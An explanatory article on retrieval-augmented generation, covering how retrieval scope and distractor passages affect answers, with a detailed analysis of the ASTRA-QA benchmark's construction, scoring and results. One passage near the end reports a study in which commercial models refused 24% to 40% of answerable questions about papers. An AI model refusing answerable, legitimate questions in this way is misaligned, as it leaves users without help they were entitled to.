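# Retrieval scope and distractors in retrieval-augmented generation: how answers change as the search corpus widens

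## Searching a corpus before answering: the parts and the terms

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a system that joined a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. A language model's training data ends at some date and leaves out private material, so the model lacks information such as yesterday's news or a client's files. Retraining the model on that material is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it if the developer does not release the model's weights. Adding documents to a searchable collection, or removing them, is easier. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic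 Era*, describe RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it lacks.

Whoever sets up a retrieval-augmented generation system has to decide which documents it searches. For a question about one contract, the system could search that contract alone, every contract with the same supplier, or everything on the company's servers. The answer may differ in each case even though the contract has not changed. The explanation lies in what the system does between receiving the question and answering it.

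### One question, step by step

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*?" A passage about the actor Sala Baker, who played the villain Sauron, contains the answer, and the system has to find that passage among all the others in the corpus.

The search corpus is the set of documents that the search step may look in for a given question. Before any question arrives, the system splits each document into chunks, or passages, and indexes them so that it can retrieve each one as a unit. Karpukhin and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Other systems measure chunks in tokens (words or pieces of words) and let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them. *Classifying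 and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), for instance, uses chunks of 128 tokens with an overlap of 25 for one dataset.

Tang and colleagues point out that cutting a text into fixed-length chunks can split a thought and leave a fragment in the index. There is still a reason for chunking as context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) grow. *ChunkRank* (2026) gives windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but notes that cost still rises with the length of the text.

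When the question arrives, the retriever ranks the chunks by how well they match it. There are two main ways to compute the match.

Lexical retrieval looks for words that the question and a text share, usually scoring them with a formula called BM25. A shared word counts for more if few documents in the corpus contain it, and the score also depends on how often the word occurs in the text and how long the text is. Stanford University's *Okapi BM25* builds up the formula term by term. Lexical retrieval works well for names, code and serial numbers, but badly for the question about Sauron, which has "bad guy" where the passage has "villain".

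Dense retrieval gets around the difference in wording. A neural network converts the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers (768 of them in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues). Training adjusts the network so that a question and the passages that answer it end up close together. The score is then a simple product of two vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q(q) is the embedding of the question and E_P(p) is the embedding of the passage. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It equals the dot product when both vectors have length 1. A passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all passage embeddings in advance. Lexical and dense retrieval tend to fail on different questions. Hybrid retrieval, a common approach, runs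 both and merges the rankings.

Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it supports an answer. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2026) present this resemblance as an approximation to what the user needs. A search can therefore return distractors, which are passages that resemble the question but do not support its answer, such as a review of another fantasy film with a memorable bad guy. A random document, such as a page on crop irrigation, has nothing to do with the question.

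The system keeps only the k highest-ranked passages, called the "top-k". Karpukhin and colleagues describe k as usually small, 20 to 100 out of their 21 million passages. Some systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reorders these candidates. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a pipeline that selects k candidates by cosine similarity, reranks them, and passes on a smaller number, k′.

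Tang and colleagues write that developers tune the initial search for recall and use reranking for precision. Recall is the share of the supporting passages in the corpus that the search returns, and precision is the share of the returned passages that are supporting. If the initial search returns 100 candidates, a reranker can move a good passage up from rank 80 but not from rank 101, because it only receives the first 100.

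The reader, the language model that writes the answer, receives the surviving passages and the question, normally as one long prompt. The reader may also draw on what it learned in training. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* that a designer can allow this or restrict the reader to the documents supplied. A correct answer about Sauron is weak evidence that the search worked, since most language models could name him without searching.

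In this basic system, the designer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. Much recent work is on agentic RAG, where the language model decides during the task whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Unlike a single pass, an agent can recover from a poor first search. But the fixed pipeline makes it easier to study the effect of the corpus, because with one search and one value of k, an experimenter can change only the corpus.

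### Factual and abstract questions

The question about Sauron is factual, and one good passage is enough to answer it. Retrievers are usually scored on the same basis. Karpukhin and colleagues use top-k accuracy, the fraction of questions for which at least one of the k retrieved passages contains the answer. If k is 20, a question counts as a success when one passage contains the answer, even if the other nineteen are useless.

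An abstract question needs an answer synthesised from much of a document or from several documents. *ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of such questions. One of them is how two families of methods for program repair, the automatic fixing of software faults, differ in approach and capabilities. The first family adapts machine translation, treating the faulty code as text in one language and the corrected code as its translation. The second relies on large language models. The reference answer lists 17 topics, including sequence-to-sequence models, the copy mechanism and the attention mechanism.

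A single chunk is unlikely to cover all 17. Some are probably in a passage on translation methods, some in a passage on language models, and a few in places whose wording barely resembles the question. A search that returns one excellent passage and nineteen useless ones works well for the question about Sauron but badly for the one about program repair. Recall matters a great deal for abstract questions, and top-k accuracy is a poor measure of it.

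The line between the two kinds is not sharp. In *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) separate specific questions from abstract ones, but they also divide the specific questions into simple and complex. Simple questions need one or two chunks and no reasoning, while complex ones require the reader to combine facts from several places. Their example of an abstract question is how artificial intelligence influences modern education.

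The broadest questions are about a collection as a whole. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, use the example "What are the main themes in the dataset?" They argue that ordinary RAG fails on this question because it retrieves individually relevant records, and no small set of records contains the answer. Adding a thousand documents to the corpus may also change the main themes, and with them the correct answer. The program-repair question is easier to study in this respect because its correct answer can stay the same while the corpus around its sources expands.

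### What the system may search and what the reader receives

Retrieval scope is how wide the search corpus is relative to the documents that support the answer. It is easy to confuse with distractor load, which is the number or share of distractors among the passages that reach the reader after the search.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the corpus for the program-repair question is two survey papers cut into 60 chunks, nine of which support the answer. A dense retriever passes on the top ten chunks, of which six support the answer and four are distractors. The table compares this setup with four variations of it.

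| Search corpus | k | Supporting passages | Distractors | Distractor load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two surveys (60 chunks) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| The surveys plus 5,000 chunks on crop irrigation | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Two surveys (60 chunks) | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| The surveys plus 5,000 chunks on code translation and bug detection | 10 | 3 | 7 | 70% |
| The surveys plus a third survey of program repair (40 chunks) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |

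Adding the irrigation papers makes the corpus more than 80 times larger, but the reader receives the same ten passages as before. The new chunks score below the top ten, and the old chunks keep their scores because a dense score depends only on the question and the passage. With BM25, the order could shift a little, since the rarity of a word depends on the whole corpus.

In the third row, the corpus is back to its original scope of 60 chunks. Raising k to 20 adds the next ten passages, two of them supporting and eight not, which raises the load to 60%. Recall also improves, from six of the nine supporting chunks to eight. Better coverage therefore sometimes comes with a higher load, and whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the reader performs with distractors present.

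Scope and load both increase in the fourth row. The added papers, on code translation and bug detection, share much of their vocabulary with papers on program repair. Five chunks from the added papers enter the top ten and push out three supporting passages and two of the old distractors. The irrigation case added the same number of chunks, so corpus size alone is a poor guide to the effect of widening.

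In the last row, by contrast, widening the corpus improves the material the reader receives. The third survey contributes three supporting chunks to the top ten, which displace two distractors and one weaker supporting chunk. It may also cover a topic that the first two surveys omitted, which even a perfect search of the original corpus could not have found.

### Where a wider corpus can change the answer

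Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard retrieval as the main decision point of a RAG system because it determines which parts of the corpus the reader can use. The reader in a basic system therefore receives only the handful of passages in the prompt, and two thousand extra documents affect the answer only if they change those passages. The extra documents can have effects in the ranking, in the limited room for passages, and in the reader.

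Every chunk added to the corpus is ranked against the existing ones. If five new chunks score higher than a supporting passage at rank 8, the passage drops to rank 13, even though neither the passage nor the question has changed. Useful new material can also enter the results this way, as with the third survey.

The passage that moved from rank 8 to rank 13 still reaches the reader if k is 20, but not if k is 10. Designers often have little room to raise k. Zhou and colleagues set k to 4 to stay within a limit of 8,096 tokens, which gives about 4,800 tokens of evidence with their standard chunks of 1,200 tokens. The basic system that Wang and colleagues test takes ten chunks of 512 tokens, or 5,120 tokens in total. These amounts of evidence do not grow with the corpus, so an answer that needs 17 topics has to fit its evidence into the same few thousand tokens whether the search covers two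 papers or 2,000.

The reader then answers from the passages it receives. It may miss a supporting passage among the distractors, or include a plausible topic from a distractor in the answer. Gao and colleagues warn that irrelevant content can dilute a model's focus on the key details. The answer alone rarely shows which of these happened. Tang and colleagues note that, in evaluation generally, a score for the final answer does not distinguish evidence that the search never found from evidence that it found but the model did not use. If the program-repair answer lacks the copy mechanism, the relevant passage may have dropped to rank 13, or it may have been in the prompt but gone unused. A larger k or a better reranker could help in the first case but not in the second.

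## How a benchmark varies the search corpus while keeping the answer fixed

ASTRA-QA, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, has 869 abstract questions over 2,095 documents. Each question comes with a fixed list of topics that a good answer should cover. Each system answers every question three times, searching a wider corpus each time.

### Building the questions and the reference answers

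The documents are research papers and news articles. Some of the papers come from the 2023 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its peer reviews. Others are survey papers, which review the work on a subject, or come from an existing tagged collection of research on personal informatics (tools that help people track data about themselves). Wang and colleagues also collected more than 4,700 comments on the documents, which include reviewers' summaries and criticisms, the tags, and the descriptive data attached to news articles. These comments are useful raw material because they already condense what a document is about.

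OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafted questions and answers from the documents and comments, with a different prompt for each of five question types. Nearly half of the questions (422) ask for a summary of a single document, usually named by its title. Another 99 compare two things, like the program-repair question in the previous section, and 42 compare three or more. The 150 enumeration questions ask for a list of items under one theme. The last 156 are temporal questions about the news, such as what US–China economic interactions imply for consumer costs. Wang and colleagues intended the temporal type to cover change over time, but they prompted GPT-4o only for a list of points that several articles make about one subject.

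A reference answer is a set of short phrases, 17 on average. For comparisons and enumerations, GPT-4o took the phrases from survey passages that already contrast the methods or go through the items. For summaries, the prompt includes the peer reviews and an instruction to list more than ten technical terms that capture the paper's contributions, methods and "major technical concerns". A reviewer's concern may not appear in the paper, and a system that searches only the papers cannot find it. Summary scores therefore have a ceiling below 100%, but it is the same at every scope, so it has little effect on comparisons between scopes.

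GPT-4o also refined the drafts. To check a question, the pipeline retrieved ten related documents from outside the question's evidence, and the model judged whether the question depended on anything beyond that evidence. To fill gaps in an answer, the pipeline retrieved five similar questions as a source of candidate topics. The model added a candidate to the answer if the original evidence and comments supported it. It put rejected candidates that still looked plausible on a second list of unsupported topics. After the model merged duplicates, reviewers manually removed low-quality questions.

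Where the second list comes from affects how to read the scores. An unsupported topic on the list typically belongs in the answer to a neighbouring question. For the program repair question, it might be a technique for locating bugs, which a nearby paper covers at length.

### Three scopes of unequal width

In the narrow scope (SIMPLE), the system searches only the documents that directly support the question. For a summary, this is the one paper being summarized. For the clustered scope (MIDDLE), Wang and colleagues group semantically related questions into 54 clusters and merge the supporting documents of each cluster into one corpus. In the pooled scope (HARD), the system searches all the documents that belong to the question's type. For a two-way comparison, that is 54 documents, a small fraction of the benchmark's 2,095.

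The table shows how large these corpora are. Wang and colleagues report the number of questions and documents, and the token counts for clusters and pools. The tokens per document and growth factors are calculated from those figures and do not appear in their paper.

| Question type | Questions | Documents in pool | Tokens per document | Tokens per cluster | Tokens in pool | Growth from cluster to pool |
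|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document summary | 422 | 422 | 22,900 | 322,700 | 9,681,600 | 30.0× |
| Two-way comparison | 99 | 54 | 29,000 | 597,200 | 1,565,400 | 2.6× |
| Multi-way comparison | 42 | 57 | 29,300 | 457,500 | 1,670,700 | 3.7× |
| Enumeration | 150 | 64 | 27,000 | 427,400 | 1,728,300 | 4.0× |
| Temporal | 156 | 1,579 | 900 | 120,500 | 1,434,200 | 11.9× |

The five pools total 16.1 million tokens, slightly more than the amount of distinct text, because some documents serve more than one question type.

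For summaries, the corpus grows from about 45 chunks of 512 tokens in the average paper to 630 in the average cluster (14-fold) and 18,900 in the pool (another 30-fold). The task also changes. In the narrow scope, the retriever cannot pick the wrong paper because every chunk comes from the right one. In the pool, only about one chunk in 422 comes from the right paper, and most of that paper's chunks are unlikely to repeat the title given in the question.

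The corpora for comparison and enumeration questions widen differently from those for summaries. The average cluster for two-way comparisons already holds 38% of its pool, so the last step, to the full pool, adds relatively little. One reason is that these clusters share documents. The five clusters add up to 1.9 times the size of the pool, while the 30 summary clusters add up to exactly one pool. The first step is harder to estimate for comparisons and enumerations because the published table has no column for narrow corpora. The clustered scope is 16 to 21 times as large as the narrow one if one average document supports each question, and 8 to 10 times as large if two do. Under either assumption, most of the widening happens in the first step, whereas for summaries the second step is larger.

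The news pool's seven clusters add up to 59% of its tokens, so at least 41% of the text is in articles that belong to no cluster and presumably support none of the questions. In the summary pool, by contrast, every document is the source for one of the questions.

The same drop in score between the clustered and pooled scopes can therefore have different explanations. A flat score on two-way comparisons may only mean that the corpus hardly grew. Averages over all 869 questions are also hard to interpret, because summaries make up 48.6% of the questions and their corpus grows by far the most in the final step.

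ASTRA-QA changes the number of documents and their resemblance to the question together, so its scores cannot separate the two effects. Clustering adds the nearest neighbours first, so the step to the pool mostly adds documents that are less like the question. Like the irrigation papers in the previous section, these documents may displace few supporting passages. Three corpus sizes also show little about the shape of a decline, and a longer series of nested corpora would show it better.

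### Scoring an answer by its topics

To score an answer, GPT-5.1 (a later OpenAI model) extracts the topics in it. The model's input is the question, the answer, the reference topics and the list of unsupported topics. If a topic in the answer is equivalent to a listed one, the model reuses the listed wording; otherwise it writes a new label. It is prompted to be "very strict" about equivalence.

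Let A be the set of reference topics and Â the set of topics extracted from the answer. S is the part of Â that matches something in A, and C is the part of A that the answer covers. The three coverage scores are

topic precision = |S| / max(1, |Â|)

topic recall = |C| / |A|

topic F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The vertical bars stand for the number of topics in a set, and the "max" prevents division by zero when an answer contains no topics.

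Two further scores use the list of unsupported topics, H. If C_H is the part of H that turns up in the answer, then

unsupported-topic share = |C_H| / |H|

unsupported-topic rate = the share of answers for which |C_H| > 0

Suppose a question has ten reference topics and two listed unsupported topics. A system's answer contains eight topics. Five match the reference, one is on the unsupported list, and two are on neither list. Precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and recall is 5/10, or 50%, so F1 is about 55.6%. The unsupported-topic share is 1/2, and the answer counts as a failure in the unsupported-topic rate. The two unlisted topics lower precision but don't affect the unsupported-topic scores, even if the system made them up.

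Many questions have no list of unsupported topics. The formulas give these questions a score of zero, but Wang and colleagues seem to leave them out of the published averages. Only four of the 150 enumeration questions have a list. If the other 146 counted as zeros, the rate for that type could not exceed 2.7%, yet the paper reports rates of up to 33.3%. The unsupported-topic rate therefore appears to be averaged over fewer questions than F1 is, and for enumeration questions over so few that one answer can change it by several points.

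### Where a fixed reference can mislead

The reference topics come from the designated evidence and stay the same at every scope. This makes scores from different scopes comparable, but it also means a system gets no credit for a valid point from another document in the pool. In the worked example, suppose the two unlisted topics are correct and come from a second survey. They still lower precision. If the reference had included them, it would have had 12 topics and the answer would have matched seven, for an F1 of 70% instead of 55.6%.

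How often this happens should depend on the type of question. Adding other papers to the corpus does not change what a summary of one paper should contain. But an enumeration question calls for as many relevant items as possible, and a second survey may well supply more of them. The check with ten outside documents tests whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether other documents could add to it. For enumerations and news questions, some of the measured loss from widening the corpus may therefore reflect good material that the reference lacks.

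An older method of scoring by key points handles this differently. In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations, introduced "nuggets", facts that a good answer should contain. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated the method for retrieval-augmented generation in *The Great Nugget Recall*. They draw nuggets from the passages judged relevant in a corpus of 113 million, so any of those passages can add a point to the list. They also separate vital nuggets from merely useful ones, whereas ASTRA-QA gives every topic the same weight. But a list drawn from the whole corpus might grow with the corpus. If it does, lower recall could mean either a worse answer or a longer list.

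A system can include an unsupported topic while faithfully repeating a passage it retrieved. The candidates for these topics come from similar questions, so the documents behind them are likely to enter the corpus in the clustered scope. In a summary of one paper, including such a topic is still an error, because the technique belongs to a different paper. In an enumeration, the topic may be a correct item that GPT-4o rejected because the designated evidence did not mention it. If a system includes an unsupported topic in the narrow scope, there must be another explanation, such as the model's training knowledge or a mistake in the list. These cases provide a baseline for judging the wider scopes. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as diagnostics for specific targets, not as a complete measure of factual accuracy.

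Matching by topic also ignores what the answer claims about the topic. The references for comparison questions list each method's topics separately, but the formulas combine them into a single set. An answer that attributed the copy mechanism to the wrong family of program-repair methods could still get credit for mentioning it.

The scores also depend on GPT-5.1, which extracts the topics and decides what matches. Evidence from exam grading suggests that the choice of model matters less than the reference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between the configurations explained only 0.2%. Stronger models gave much the same grades. On 12 of the questions, removing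 the detailed criteria from the grading guide but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing both lowered the reliability coefficient (the share of score variance that reflects real differences between answers) from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

This suggests that ASTRA-QA's topic lists are the more likely source of error. GPT-4o drafted those lists, whereas exam boards wrote the official answers in Lin's experiment.

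Automatic scoring is also more reliable for averages than for single questions. Pradeep and colleagues compared their fully automatic scores with scores produced when human assessors edited the nuggets and matched them to answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.887 for the ranking of whole systems, but it averaged only 0.490 for rankings on individual questions, or 0.662 when the automatic process used the human-edited nuggets. The average over 422 summaries in ASTRA-QA is therefore more reliable than the average over 42 multi-way comparisons, and neither is much evidence about any one answer.

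### Why not ask a judge which answer is better?

Much of the earlier work on abstract questions used pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two systems' answers to the same question and picks the better one. This method needs no reference answer, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. Eleven systems form 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons per question if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas topic scoring requires scoring only 11 answers. Wang and colleagues tried both methods on 200 questions in the narrow scope. Pairwise judging in both orders took 154,784 seconds (43 hours) and 36.6 million tokens, while topic scoring took 7,474 seconds (about two hours) and 1.7 million tokens.

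Each pair of answers has to be judged in both orders because the order affects the verdict. In a contest between two search modes of LightRAG, a graph-based system, the first mode won 33% of the time when its answer came first and 47% when it came second. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger swings on questions about meeting transcripts. With GPT-4o as the judge, a graph-based system beat ordinary RAG on comprehensiveness 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. With the newer GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were 44% and 12%.

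Averaging the results from both answer orders doesn't remove a preference for longer answers. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of LightRAG's answers to the same questions. One set won 90% to 10% because its answers were longer and always came first. Even after they corrected for order, a difference of 25 tokens, in answers of about 200, could produce a gap of more than 50 points in the win rate. Under the usual procedure, LightRAG beat ordinary RAG 72% to 28%. It lost slightly when they made the answers similar in length, judged them in both orders and repeated the whole comparison 25 times.

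Wang and colleagues conclude that topic scores and pairwise judging rank systems consistently, but their main comparison covers only five selected systems, and the full results in the appendix support the conclusion less well. HiRAG, which organises the corpus into a hierarchy, has the highest topic precision and recall of all eleven systems in the narrow scope, yet it loses to six of the other ten in pairwise judging of comprehensiveness. Against ArchRAG, another hierarchical system, HiRAG wins 1% of the time, although its topic recall is almost ten points higher. The topic scores cover all 869 questions and the pairwise comparisons only 200, but sampling can hardly explain a gap that large. Answer length may partly explain the disagreement.

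Topic coverage also differs from what readers prefer. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, scored about 5,100 pairs of answers from search-based systems by their nuggets and compared the results with users' votes. When users had picked a winner, that answer also had the higher nugget score in 53% to 55% of cases. The rest were ties or reversals. Agreement was 56% to 59% on questions that required a lot of knowledge, which are closest to those in ASTRA-QA. In one reversal, a user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred the answer about cooking to the one about history and nutrition.

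A more basic problem with using pairwise judging to study retrieval scope is that a win rate depends on the opponent, whose answers also change when the corpus widens. If every system covered half as many topics in the pooled scope as in the narrow one, topic recall would fall by half, but the win rates could stay the same.

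## How answers to abstract questions changed as the corpus widened

Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on ASTRA-QA. One is basic RAG, the fixed pipeline, and the other seven first organise the corpus into a graph or a tree. Two of these seven have several search modes, which makes eleven configurations. All eleven used the same reader, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and the same embedding model, nomic-embed-text.

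The other settings mostly followed each method's own recommendations, so the methods may differ in how much text they pass to the reader. This complicates comparisons between methods more than comparisons between scopes, where only the corpus changes.

### Scores at each scope

The table gives the scores in percent. The rows for all eleven configurations are simple averages of the published figures.

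| Measure | Narrow | Clustered | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic F1, all eleven | 50.7 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| Topic F1, basic RAG | 45.0 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| Topic recall, all eleven | 47.6 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Topic recall, basic RAG | 42.7 | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| Topic precision, all eleven | 64.8 | 57.5 | 52.8 |
| Topic precision, basic RAG | 55.6 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Unsupported-topic rate, all eleven | 23.5 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
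| Unsupported-topic rate, basic RAG | 27.2 | 12.4 | 22.6 |

Topic F1 fell in all eleven configurations each time the corpus widened. The average fell by 10.6 points when the corpus grew from the question's own sources to a cluster, and by another 3.7 when it grew to the full pool. The first widening therefore accounted for about three quarters of the average loss, and for nearly all of the loss in basic RAG (20.8 of 21.3 points).

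The total loss varies widely by configuration, from 1.3 to 33.2 points, and KET-RAG alone accounts for more than a third of the average loss in the second step.

The losses do not correspond to the amount of text added. For summaries, which are nearly half of the questions, the first step multiplies the corpus by 14 and the second by 30. One likely reason is that clustering adds the most similar documents first. Some scores may also have been so low in the clustered scope that they had little further to fall.

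### Missing topics and wrong topics

Basic RAG's recall fell by 56% of its starting value between the narrow and pooled scopes, and its precision fell by 28%. The lower recall means that answers left out more of the reference topics. The drop in precision is harder to interpret, because precision can fall even when answers contain no more errors than before.

Suppose basic RAG performed exactly at its average on the program-repair question, which has 17 reference topics. In the narrow scope, it would cover about 7.3 of them. At 55.6% precision, its answer would contain about 13 topics, of which 5.8 would match nothing in the reference. In the pooled scope, it would cover 3.2 reference topics in an answer of about eight, leaving 4.8 unmatched. Precision would fall because the answer lost about four correct topics, even though it also lost about one unmatched topic.

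This estimate only works if most answers are close to the average. A refusal to answer and a summary of the wrong paper both get zero for precision and recall, even though the summary may contain a dozen wrong topics and the refusal contains none. If the pooled scope produced many summaries of the wrong paper, wrong topics could have become more common without any visible change in the averages. The published scores establish that omissions increased, but not whether errors did.

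The unsupported-topic rate is a partial check, and it rose at both steps in eight of the eleven configurations. For most systems, then, widening the corpus led to answers that covered fewer of the right topics and were more likely to include a listed wrong one.

Basic RAG is an exception, as its unsupported-topic rate fell from 27.2% to 12.4% and then rose to 22.6%. Shorter answers may explain the fall, since an answer with fewer topics has fewer chances to include an unsupported one. By the same estimate as before, a typical answer shrank from about 13 topics to about eight in the first step. A proportional fall would have taken the rate to about 17%, so shorter answers could account for much of the change. Across methods, the three configurations with the lowest overall F1, including basic RAG, also have the three lowest unsupported-topic rates, which supports this explanation.

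Answer length cannot explain the later rise to 22.6%, because the estimated number of topics barely changed between the clustered and pooled scopes. New documents are not an obvious cause either, since the sources of the listed topics were probably already in the corpus at the clustered scope. Some of the rise may be chance.

The unsupported-topic rate also covers a different mix of questions from F1, because the published averages seem to leave out questions with no list of unsupported topics. Further evidence of this is that basic RAG's reported overall rate is 20.7%, while weighting its rate for each question type by the full number of questions gives 12.3%.

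News questions seem to dominate the overall rate. HiRAG's overall rate is 32.1%, with 56.0% on temporal questions and no more than 14.8% on any other type. Temporal questions must therefore carry at least 42% of the weight in that average, although they are only 18% of the benchmark. By contrast, only four enumeration questions have lists, which gives twelve answers across the three scopes. One method's 33.3% on this type therefore represents four answers, and basic RAG's 16.7% represents two.

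### The weight of the summaries

The next table breaks topic F1 down by question type. Each score is an average over the three scopes.

| Question type | Share of questions | Basic RAG | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document summary | 48.6% | 14.8 | 66.9 |
| Two-way comparison | 11.4% | 63.7 | 66.9 |
| Multi-way comparison | 4.8% | 52.3 | 68.6 |
| Enumeration | 17.3% | 56.3 | 68.1 |
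| Temporal | 18.0% | 23.8 | 33.5 |

Basic RAG ranks ninth of the eleven configurations on abstract questions, with an overall F1 of 31.0, largely because it does poorly on one task, summarising a paper that the question identifies by title. It has the lowest score on these summaries, but the third highest on two-way comparisons and the second highest on temporal questions. Without the summaries, its average would be 46.2, which would put it third.

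The same imbalance affects the comparison between scopes. Wang and colleagues report scores by scope and by question type, but they don't break down each scope's scores by question type, so we can't tell which questions lost the most. Two extreme cases are both consistent with basic RAG's published F1 at every scope and its average of 14.8 on summaries.

| Hypothetical F1 for basic RAG | Narrow | Clustered | Pooled |
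|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: summaries | 44.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case A: all other questions | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| Case B: summaries | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Case B: all other questions | 73.5 | 33.1 | 32.1 |

In case A, widening the corpus makes the summaries much worse and doesn't affect the other questions. In case B, the summaries are equally bad at every scope, and the other questions lose more than half their score. The truth is probably between the two, but it seems closer to case A. In the narrow scope, all ten chunks come from the right paper and make up about a fifth of it, so an F1 of only 14.8 would be surprisingly low. In the wider scopes, the search can return chunks from the wrong paper, which would bring the score closer to zero.

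Stronger reader models have a similar problem with questions that depend on a paper's identity. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked five leading commercial models questions that referred to a research paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. The pool contained that paper and ten others. The models refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given retrieved paragraphs, and 13% to 18% when given all eleven papers in full. There were only 38 answerable questions.

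Temporal questions were the hardest type, with a best score of 33.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the much larger set of documents and the methods' inability to select evidence by date. The first reason is only partly convincing because the news pool, despite having by far the most documents, contains less text than any other pool. The second is doubtful because these questions ask for lists of points, not for change over time.

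The form of the reference answers may matter more. For the question on US–China trade, the topics include "Rising prices affecting households", which could be worded in many ways. A reference for a research paper consists mostly of technical terms, such as "copy mechanism", which vary less in wording. A judge instructed to match strictly will probably miss more valid answers about news. If so, the low temporal scores are partly due to the scoring and would be low at any scope.

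### How much of the change could be chance?

Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their figures allow a cautious estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. The standard error then depends on how much scores vary from question to question. That variation is unpublished here, but for scores between 0 and 1 the standard error cannot be much larger than

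√( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the average score and n is the number of questions. This is the exact formula for answers that are simply right or wrong, and Miller notes that it tends to overstate the error for fractional scores such as F1.

For basic RAG, with 869 questions, the formula gives at most 1.7 points in the narrow scope, 1.5 in the clustered scope and 1.4 in the pooled scope. If the three sets of scores were independent, the 95% margin would be 4.4 points for the change from narrow to clustered and 4.0 for the change from clustered to pooled. Basic RAG lost 20.8 points in the first step, far more than the margin, but only 0.5 in the second, so it may have lost nothing between the cluster and the pool. Only three of the eleven configurations lost more than their margin in the second step.

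All eleven configurations fell in the second step, which is some evidence of a real decline. This evidence is weaker than eleven separate experiments would provide, because the configurations share their questions, reader and embedding model.

The scores are not independent, because every scope uses the same questions. Miller recommends comparing the scores question by question, which removes the variation in question difficulty and usually narrows the margin of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that researchers can detect much smaller differences if they also average several answers to each question. Wang and colleagues report neither analysis.

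Related questions, by contrast, widen the margin of error. ASTRA-QA contains groups of questions that draw on the same documents, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. Tripling the margin for basic RAG's first loss gives about 13 points, still well below the loss of 20.8 points.

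Results from the smaller samples are much less certain. The score on the 42 multi-way comparisons could have a margin of error of up to 15 points, compared with 3.4 for the 422 summaries. Wang and colleagues do not say how many questions they averaged to get the unsupported-topic rate. If there were 100, the margin of error for basic RAG's rise from 12.4% to 22.6% would be about 10 points, roughly the size of the rise itself.

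### One reader and one embedding model

Confidence intervals would only reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different embedding model or reader might change the result. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of ASTRA-QA with a stronger reader, so evidence on the effect of a stronger reader has to come from other benchmarks.

The choice of embedding model can greatly affect how much retrieval worsens as the corpus widens. *FormBench* (2026) compares ten models on searching patents for formulations, as the number of distractor passages grows from about 23,000 to 749,000. It uses nDCG@10, which rewards ranking relevant passages high among the first ten results. All ten models got worse, with reported losses of 31% to 82% of the starting score. Models with extra training on the task lost the least. A Nomic model with such training lost 36%, but Wang and colleagues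 used their Nomic model without extra training. ASTRA-QA's decline is therefore a poor guide to how large the decline would be with another embedding model.

A weak reader could also hide part of the effect if it makes little use of good passages even when it receives them. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) compares several retrieval methods using a reader with 220 million parameters. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, the methods differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 5 when GPT-4o-mini was the reader. But on questions about research papers, the differences were about as large with either reader. Qwen3-8B is also about 36 times the size of the small reader, so the problem may be less serious in ASTRA-QA.

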